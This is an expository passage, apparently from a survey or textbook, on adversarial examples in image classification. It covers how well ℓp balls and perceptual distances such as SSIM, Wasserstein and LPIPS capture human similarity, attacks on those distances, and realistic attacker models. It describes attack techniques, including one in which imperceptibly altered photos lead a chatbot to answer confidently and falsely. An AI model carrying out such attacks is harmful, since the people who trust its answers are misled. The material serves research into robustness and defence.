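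An attacker may also combine changes. Suppose a classifier withstands noise in an ℓ∞ ball on 60% of pictures and rotations on 70%. Then between 30% and 60% of pictures survive both changes when each is applied alone. If the attacker can rotate a picture and then add noise, the figure may be lower still, because some pictures that survive each change alone fail when the two are combined. Engstrom and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy from spatial changes and ℓ∞ noise roughly added up.

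*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) trained on both pixel changes and spatial displacements. Its spatial attack searches a permitted set for the smooth displacements that raise the classification loss most, as PGD does for pixel values. *TaFD* (2026) is a more recent example of research on mixed attacks. Each of these defences still needs a list of changes to defend against, and a new kind of change may not be on it.

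### Does any pixel norm match what people notice?

A different norm might bring the ball closer to human judgement. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested all values of p with one experiment. Participants viewed a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change step by step, stopping when they could just see a difference. They could go back to the original to compare. Each photograph was tested with ten kinds of change. Four extra trials, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, checked whether participants were paying attention, and 42 of the 68 passed all four.

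If some ℓp norm measured what people notice, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be at the same ℓp distance from it. Checking this separately for every p would be impossible, so the researchers designed changes that make p irrelevant. Each change moves s of the picture's values by the same amount a, and its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}.$$

If two changes alter the same number of values s, every norm with p > 0 gives them equal sizes only when their amounts a are equal. Each of these norms therefore predicts that people will notice both changes at the same a. If s differs, every such norm with finite p predicts that the change with the larger s will become noticeable at a smaller a. The table compares these predictions with the median amounts, in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

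| Photograph | First change | Second change | Prediction | Median a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 288 red values around the eyes | Equal | 62 and 37 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 pixels | All three colours of 96 pixels | Equal | 57.5 and 31 |
| Panda | 30,603 values in a central square | All 268,203 values | First is larger | 6 and 9.5 |

All three predictions failed, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. People noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones. They also noticed a square on the panda sooner than a change to the whole picture, perhaps because the square had a visible edge. An ℓp norm cannot capture either effect, because it ignores where the changed pixels are.

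Sen and colleagues also tried three alternatives: the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move to turn one picture's histogram into the other's; structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern; and the distance between two pictures in the last hidden layer of a neural network. None gave a constant value at the point where people noticed a change. For the macaw, the median network distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. Of all the measures, the network distance varied most and the ℓ3 norm least, though even the ℓ3 norm varied considerably.

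The study used only three photographs, and most of its changes were artificial patterns, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a norm fits in general. For the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda, the median just-noticeable change was about four levels per value, the same as the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. People who can flip between the original and altered pictures are likely to notice smaller changes than people who see only the altered one.

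These results concern what people notice, not how they label the picture. They show that no ℓp ball matches the set of unnoticed changes. A small enough ball may still fit inside that set, which is all the restricted definition requires, but it cannot include the other unnoticed changes, such as a slight shift. The researchers surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match perception.

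### How close are robust models to human vision?

Training within a ball might still teach a network something general about how people classify pictures, which would help it outside the ball too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures on which robust networks disagree and asked people to decide between the networks' answers. They used four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with robust accuracies from 42% to 62%.

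For each pair of networks, with probabilities p and p̃, they chose two classes, A and B, and searched for a picture x that minimises

$$-\log p_A(x) - \log \tilde p_B(x).$$

The result is low only if the first network is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of changing pixels directly, so that the pictures would contain object-like shapes and not just noise. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between A and B, so every picture received ten judgements.

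Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The figures near 50% are largely a result of how the pictures were made, so they don't by themselves show a dramatic failure. When two networks give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them matches any given person. Their agreement rates therefore add up to 100%, and since each network appears in the same number of pairs, the average over all four has to be about 50%.

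The design left each network's score free to vary. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% and the others scored lower. So the result from real people shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the rest. It doesn't show how close they were, because four equally good networks would also have scored about 50%.

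For a fairer test, the researchers used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had no part in making the pictures, leaving out close relatives of the original four. On average, these networks agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, with individual networks ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is well outside the margin of error. Since chance agreement is 50%, the networks were on average less than 60% of the way from guessing to human agreement.

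Even this comparison is biased against the networks, because it uses pictures on which two robust networks had already disagreed, and other robust networks may share their mistakes. The gap between networks and people could be much smaller on ordinary photographs. The study also didn't test undefended networks on these pictures, so we can't tell whether adversarial training moved the networks' judgments closer to people's or further away.

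Other evidence suggests that it brought them closer. In experiments by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues describe, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise the picture. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) and Feather and colleagues (2023) also found that pictures designed with robust networks had effects that carried over to people. In the work by Gaziv and colleagues, small changes fooled people more easily when they came from a robust network. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found that pictures designed with robust networks controlled activity in the visual cortex of primates more strongly than those designed with ordinary ones.

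These findings are compatible with the 14-point gap, since a robust network can resemble people more than an ordinary network does but less than another person would. Adversarial training also only trains a network to keep its label unchanged near the training pictures. The generated pictures did not have to be near any photograph, so a network can disagree with people about them without losing robust accuracy. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 is too few to rule out a modest relationship.

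## Can a better measure of similarity replace the ball?

One way to improve on the ε-ball is to keep its form and change the distance. For any measure d of how different two pictures are, the set of similar inputs becomes

$$N(x) = \{\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A good distance d would be small for harmless changes, such as a one-pixel shift, and large for changes that alter the true label. It would also have usable gradients, because an attack has to search the set of similar inputs.

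### Structural similarity

To calculate structural similarity (SSIM), Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, multiply a term for brightness by a term for contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,x') + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2},$$

where μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two pictures and σ² and σ′² are their variances. With pixels between 0 and 1, the constants C₁ and C₂ are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical pictures score 1.

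Suppose a picture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. We can brighten it by adding 0.1 to every pixel, or make it noisy by randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1. The two changes have the same size in every ℓp norm, but SSIM is about 0.98 for the brighter picture and 0.89 for the noisy one. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, as in a patch of clear sky, the noisy picture scores 0.37 and the brighter one still scores 0.98. This fits the common experience that noise is easier to see on a smooth surface.

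SSIM still compares pixels at the same position, so it does badly on shifts. When the one-pixel stripes from the previous section move by one pixel, the covariance is −0.25 and SSIM is almost −1, the lowest possible score.

The set of pictures whose SSIM with the original exceeds a given value is not convex, which makes it hard to search. Hameed and György therefore limit SSIM's two factors separately, because each limit gives a convex set within a suitable region. They tested the attack on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. PGD at that radius made the network misclassify 7% of the digits. The SSIM attack made it misclassify nearly all of them, as did the elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2. Neither attack had to stay in the ℓ∞ ball, so their high success rates are unsurprising.

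SSIM can help researchers discard ruined pictures that an ℓp norm would let through. In one example, two attacks changed a picture of a 3 by nearly the same amount in ℓ1 (about 10.9), ℓ2 (2.7) and ℓ∞ (1.0). The elastic net version had an SSIM of 0.39 and was almost unrecognisable, while a version refined with SSIM scored 0.58 and was still easy to read.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material that can move from pixel to pixel. After scaling both pictures so that their brightness adds up to 1, let Π_ij be the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and let c_ij be the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

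$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j.$$

The distance between a digit on a black background and the same digit shifted by k pixels is exactly k. Moving all the brightness by k gives this distance, and no transport plan can give a smaller one because the average position of the brightness has to move by k. The distance therefore grows steadily with the shift, unlike a pixel norm.

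Calculating the transport plan exactly for a 784-pixel MNIST digit involves 784², or about 615,000, unknowns. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) made a PGD attack practical with an approximate projection based on Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of the plan.

The Wasserstein distance can still rank changes in the wrong order. Suppose someone turns an 8 into a 3 by moving 20% of its brightness an average of four pixels. The 3 is then at most 0.8 from the original, while the same 8 shifted by one pixel is at a distance of 1. Any ball around the original that includes the shifted 8 therefore also includes the 3.

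### The neural perceptual threat model

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from an ideal threat model in which the attacker may make any change that people cannot see. Nobody can compute the set of such changes, so they approximate it with a ball in LPIPS distance and call the result the neural perceptual threat model.

To calculate the distance, they run each picture through a convolutional network g with L layers. At every position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one per channel. They scale each list to length 1, which gives the normalised activations ĝ_l, and then divide by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate. Joining the results gives one long vector:

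$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights that the original LPIPS fits to human judgements, so they can use any network without collecting new judgements.

A study compared LPIPS distance with people's judgments, using seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Participants saw two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the pictures were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Each attack's average LPIPS distance, calculated with the early image classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation compares averages over groups of pictures, so LPIPS may still be a poor guide to whether people notice a change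 in a particular picture.

### Attacks and training under LPIPS

The LPIPS ball has a complicated shape, so neither the best step nor the projection of PGD has a simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate both. Let ∇ be the gradient of the margin loss and J the matrix of slopes of φ with respect to the pixels. The best small step of perceptual size η solves

$$\max_\delta \; \nabla \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta,$$

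and points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇. For example, suppose two pixels affect the loss equally, but φ changes ten times as fast with the second as with the first. An ordinary ℓ2 step moves both pixels by the same amount, while the perceptual step moves the first 100 times as far as the second. The attack, called Perceptual PGD, approximates this direction without inverting the matrix and then moves the picture back into the LPIPS ball.

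Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')\Big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\, d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball. The attack makes five runs, starting with λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by 10 after each run that ends outside the ball. If the last result is still outside, a projection moves it back into the ball.

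Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the classifier on pictures from a faster version of LPA, which runs once and skips the final projection. Some training pictures therefore fall outside the ball, which would be unacceptable in a test but does little harm in training. The distance can come from a separate network or from the classifier itself. If it comes from the classifier, the distance changes during training.

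The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The five attacks in the middle columns are about equally visible, and PAT used none of them in training. "Warps" refers to the spatial attack of Xiao and colleagues, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that JPEG compression stores.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warps | Colour | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
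| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

"All five" is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under all five attacks. PAT with AlexNet more than doubles this score compared with ℓ2 training and is about as accurate on unaltered pictures. The gain comes mainly from better accuracy against warps and colour changes.

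On CIFAR-10 the benefit is less clear. A network trained on the worst of four attacks classified 21.4% of the pictures correctly under all four, compared with 21.9% for PAT with its own distance and 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet. PAT took a quarter of the training time and did not train on those attacks. But the AlexNet version was only 71.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on all four attacks, and 28.7% accurate in the usual ℓ∞ ball, compared with 49.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ training. LPA at a distance of 0.5 reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8%, so most pictures still have an adversarial example in the LPIPS ball after PAT.

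### What LPIPS shows about the ordinary ball

Attacks with the same ℓ∞ radius can have very different LPIPS distances. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, almost every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 used nearly the whole budget. The average LPIPS distance was 0.067, close to that of a two-pixel crop, but the distance for one picture reached 0.385.

The choice of measure matters too. By SSIM, the attacked pictures were much more similar to the originals (0.892) than the cropped ones were (0.696).

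LPIPS values from different papers may not be on the same scale. The formula printed in *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) adds up squared differences without taking a square root. If the weights were all 1, a distance of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version would be 0.25 in this one.

### Distances in a generator's latent space

An image generator turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture g(z). A small change to z might turn a face slightly or alter the lighting, which changes thousands of pixels. We can then count a picture g(z′) as similar to g(z) if z′ is in the latent ball around z, meaning ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε. With a good generator, most of these pictures look realistic, but they exclude anything the generator cannot produce. That may include the original picture with faint pixel noise added, so a classifier that is robust in the latent ball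 may still fail against ordinary PGD.

Equal steps in z can also cause very unequal changes in the picture. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, correct for this by measuring a small latent step v by its effect on the picture:

$$\|v\|_z^2 = v^\top J_g(z)^\top\, G\, J_g(z)\, v.$$

J_g holds the slopes of the generator's output, and the matrix G sets how much each small change to the picture counts. Someone has to choose G, which brings back the original problem. If G is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary pixel ℓ2. If G is built from the activations of an ordinary classifier, it has that classifier's weaknesses, and an optimiser can exploit them to find realistic pictures that change the label without meaningfully changing the content. Zaher and colleagues instead build G from several layers of a robust network.

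They use the distance to explain a classifier's decisions by finding the smallest meaningful change that would produce a chosen label. The optimisation has the same form as a targeted attack, but a good explanation changes something that people can see and name.

### Asking people

People can judge similarity directly, but they are too slow to take part in each step of an attack, so they can check the finished examples instead. If a panel confirms that an example's true label is unchanged, the model's error is real however far the example is from the original. People can also make the examples themselves, as they did in Tramèr and colleagues' invariance experiments. At the larger radius, changes made by hand succeeded far more often than changes made by a program.

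Automatic measures still fall well short of human consistency in judging similarity. In a common test, people see a reference picture and two distorted versions and choose the version closer to the reference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports human consistency of 83% on this test. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports scores of 63.2% for ℓ2 and 69.8% for LPIPS with AlexNet. LPIPS therefore closes about a third of the gap between ℓ2 and people.

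### Attacking the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and small changes can fool neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu tested this with 12,227 sets of three pictures, each containing a reference and two distorted versions, where all the human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They altered the version that a measure ranked as closer to try to make the measure rank it as further away. Their PGD attack could change each value by at most about four brightness levels, half the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Another attack changed only one pixel, by any amount. The table shows how often each measure ranked the versions as people did, and how often that ranking stayed the same under each attack. DISTS is a network-based measure designed to tolerate small distortions.

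| Measure | No attack | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people most often before the attacks but did worse than ℓ2, SSIM and DISTS after both. The researchers checked by eye that the changes were hard to see but did not test this with a panel of viewers.

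These attacks give a nearly invisible change a large LPIPS distance. An LPIPS ball can therefore exclude changes that people would not notice, and a classifier that is robust inside the ball may still be vulnerable to them. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for the ℓ∞ change of at most 0.05 that raised LPIPS most. For nearly every picture in their ImageNet test, the distance rose above 0.5, which they take as the point where people can see a difference. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, but that may be optimistic, since 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels and the face-photograph study described earlier found that people often spotted changes of 8 to 16 levels.

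A distance can also fail by assigning a small value to a visible change. This is the worse failure for a robustness test, because the ball may then include pictures with a different true label. An attack that maximises a classifier's error inside the LPIPS ball could find such pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues included both of their own attacks in the visibility test, which gives some evidence that this did not happen at the distances they used.

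Several groups have tried to make LPIPS more robust to attacks. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained R-LPIPS on attacked pictures. For distortions produced by neural networks, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on one of the two versions being compared lowered LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. The improvement was smaller for some other distortions, and R-LPIPS scored slightly lower than LPIPS on colourised pictures under the same attack.

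An earlier version, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies. Ghildyal and Liu tested it on pictures warped to fool ordinary LPIPS with AlexNet. The warps reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, 6% of those made by LPIPS with VGG, and 4% of those made by a version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu had redesigned to tolerate small shifts.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks, keeping the limit at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the PAT network with the AlexNet distance fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under Perceptual PGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The accuracy of the network with its own distance fell to 3.1% under Perceptual PGD and 0% under LPA. They conclude that stronger attacks easily break the defence. But in another of their tests, R-LPIPS assigned much smaller values than LPIPS to the same altered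 pictures, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes under R-LPIPS. A fair comparison would set the two limits so that the changes they allow are equally visible to people.

### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues ask what a distance would need in order to match human labels completely. They call d aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to it than any input with another label:

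$$O(x_1) = O(x) \neq O(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1) < d(x,x_2).$$

Anyone with an aligned distance could build a perfect classifier by storing one example of each label, including "none of these", and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. A new picture of a cat would be labeled correctly because it is closer to the stored cat than to any other stored example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by defining d as 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

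The 0-or-1 distance also shows that alignment is a strange standard for similarity. This distance is zero between a black kitten and a white Persian cat, and it is the same between a cat and a dog as between a cat and a bus.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for distances that are only approximately aligned. Suppose that, for each wrong label, the probability is at most η that a random picture is at least as close to that label's stored example as to the right label's. With K labels, the nearest-example classifier is then wrong with probability at most (K − 1)η. For ten labels and η = 1%, this bound is 9%, so a nearly aligned distance still gives a good classifier. For 1,000 labels and the same η, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

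A threat model requires much less than alignment. It only needs the true label to stay the same within ε of x, which a small enough ℓ∞ ball already achieves. The set becomes harder to define as it includes more of the harmless changes. LPIPS is meant as a middle ground that covers small warps and colour changes as well as noise. It relies on a trained classifier to do this, as the theorem might lead one to expect.

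### Does human similarity behave like a distance?

In mathematics, a distance must satisfy three rules. An object is at distance zero from itself and a positive distance from everything else. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that human judgements of similarity break all three rules.

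- People do not recognise all identical pairs equally well, so some objects seem more similar to themselves than others do.
- People more readily say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea.
- Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

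$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where f measures the importance of a set of features. Suppose a and b share three equally important features, while a has one of its own and b has four. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of a to b is 2.1 and that of b to a is 0.9.

Other psychologists tried to preserve the geometric view. Krumhansl (1978) added a term for how crowded the space is around each object, which can make similarity asymmetric while the underlying distance stays symmetric. Nosofsky (1991) argued that many asymmetries come from biases towards particular objects, such as familiar ones, rather than from similarity itself. The Jamaica example depends on switching the standard of similarity from geography to politics. Ordinary distances could describe the three countries under either standard alone.

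Asymmetry does little harm to the definition of an adversarial example, which always compares the altered version with the original. The set N(x) does not have to come from a true distance. The third rule matters more, because the earlier proof that well-separated pictures allow a robust nearest-neighbour classifier depends on it. The squared form of LPIPS breaks this rule. If three pictures have activations of 0, 1 and 2 along one direction, the squared distance is 1 for each short step but 4 between the first and last pictures, which is more than the two steps combined. Attacks still run under such a measure, but the proof no longer applies.

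### From a cat to a dog in small steps

We can blend a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in equal steps. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so 32 steps are enough to keep each step within 8/255 in ℓ∞. People call the first picture a cat and the last a dog. If every two neighbouring pictures had the same true label, the first and last would too, so some neighbours must have different labels.

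A smaller ε only makes the chain of pictures longer. The argument also works for SSIM, LPIPS or any other measure that changes continuously with the picture, because one can always divide the path into small enough steps. Even the ideal set of changes that people cannot see has this problem, because a person may be unable to tell any picture from the next and still easily tell the first from the last. Tramèr and colleagues' 0-or-1 distance avoids the problem only because it jumps at the boundary between classes.

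Halfway through the blend, the picture looks like a double exposure, and people might answer "none of these". A generator can produce a more natural path. Zaher and colleagues compute one by fixing the latent vectors at both ends and adjusting the ones in between to minimise the total squared difference in robust features between neighbours. The pictures can then change gradually from one class to the other while still looking realistic.

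The restricted definition partly avoids the argument because it draws balls only around pictures from a dataset, most of which are clear examples of their class. A ball around an obvious cat may contain no dogs, even though a ball around a borderline animal does. But any radius is too large for some borderline inputs, and a classifier in use may receive them.

The "none of these" label could also separate cats from dogs. If the pictures that people cannot classify form a band wider than ε between the two, no cat is within ε of a dog. But the chain still has to cross from "cat" to "none of these", and competent people will disagree about where that happens. One could replace the single true label with the share of people who choose each label, and require the classifier's probabilities to follow those shares along the chain. A panel of people would then have to label every picture in the chain.

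## What must stay the same in real attacks and in inputs other than images?

Real attackers usually have to preserve something about an input, but they rarely have to keep it within a small distance of an original. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copies of the broadcast. The match must stay watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border, so the change can be large and obvious.

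Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they may submit. They describe five:

- indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect;
- content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may make any change that keeps its content, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person;
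- non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input;
- content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything with the required content or function, such as any email that advertises a product;
- unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

An attacker who makes a non-suspicious, content-constrained or unconstrained input can build it from scratch, so there may be no original x from which to measure the distance ‖x′ − x‖. The table gives cases for each action space.

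| Action space | Case | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | No convincing case found in 2018 | – |
| Content-preserving | Pirated broadcast that must stay watchable | Untargeted |
| Non-suspicious | Voice command hidden in an advertisement | Targeted: one command |
| Non-suspicious | Banned visitor who alters their face to avoid recognition | Untargeted |
| Non-suspicious | Visitor who alters their face to pass for one person with access | Targeted: that person |
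| Content-constrained | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement | Untargeted |
| Unconstrained | Fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Targeted: the owner |

The attacker's action space can depend on who is watching or listening. A hidden voice command has to sound harmless only if somebody is in the room, and even then the attack fails if the device confirms the command aloud. If nobody is there, the attack is unconstrained, and the attacker can play any sound. Viewers of a pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they may tolerate obvious changes that would alert a guard at a door.

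The guard also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a face recognition system shows the guard a photograph of the person it has recognised. A visitor who wants to pass for that person then needs a disguise that fools the guard too, such as a high-quality mask. If competent people would also take the visitor for the target t, then O(x′) = t, and a system that outputs t makes no error under the broad definition, even though the intruder gets in.

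### Do attackers need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and found none. A subtle change can help an attacker, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who cannot find one will make a visible change or start from a different input.

They also examined the examples that researchers used to motivate work on small perturbations. The most common was a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker can get the same result by knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Another example was a cheque that a bank's machine reads as a larger amount. A teller who looks at the image of the cheque would notice the mismatch and reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery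 may work better.

An attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier because it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how much such errors matter. He argues that security depends less on how many errors a classifier makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also thinks that the choice between two classifiers should depend on how often attackers are present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points. It improves overall accuracy if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

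$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model loses about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains about 44 under attack in the usual ℓ∞ ball, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published estimate of 7.1% for this threshold for a different defence. Both figures assume that every attacker stays inside the ball.

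Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model on changes outside the epsilon-ball that only had to keep the digit readable. When they altered the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, and took a median of six queries. These changes were so large in ℓp distance that a ball big enough to include them would also contain other digits, so no defence based on a ball could cover them.

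Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues defend the epsilon-ball as a well-defined exercise, not as a model of real attackers. One of their reasons, unrelated to attackers, is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. On ordinary test pictures the gap is now small, but under attack it is very large.

On this view, a score in the ball is a laboratory result, not a claim about security. Gilmer and colleagues accept such research if its authors say what it is for. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the ball as a toy problem whose solution would help with other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues object that this has not happened, since the best defences train directly on the ball and give little protection outside it. Engstrom and colleagues' results with rotations and shifts support this objection.

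Researchers have since proposed cases where the change must be hard to see. *AdVersarial* (2018) studies ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. A publisher wants the blocker to miss an advertisement without spoiling the page for readers. The paper's attacks evaded or detected the blockers nearly 100% of the time. But readers might tolerate a visible border or pattern, so this case seems closer to a content-preserving attack.

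*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger candidate. Someone asks a chatbot about a picture, for example whether a news photograph is real. An attacker has altered the picture so that the chatbot answers as if it showed something else. The person sees an ordinary photograph and a confident answer, with no sign that the two do not match. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harm is possible only because the change is imperceptible.

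This is a realistic threat, but it does not quite meet Gilmer and colleagues' definition of an indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker chooses the picture, and the person usually doesn't see the original, so the altered version only has to look normal. For pictures with prominent writing, such as medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues raised ε from 8/255 to 32/255. People in the face-photograph study usually spotted the altered picture at an ε of 16/255, but they had the original beside it.

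### What real incidents show

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector's results were uncertain for about 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that people had used for decades.

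This sample cannot settle the question, because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An attacker with gradients could aim for a confident error, as Biggio and colleagues did in their attack on PDF detectors, and the sample would not include such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The query attacks on ImageNet models described earlier often needed thousands of queries per picture. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contest shows that experts can evade a detector without an optimisation method. Repeated queries are harder against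 a complete system than against a single model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks. It also gives no immediate result that an attacker could learn from.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from a failure to follow basic security and privacy practices. They warn that few reports exist and that these often omit details of the company and the system, so the attackers' motives remain unclear.

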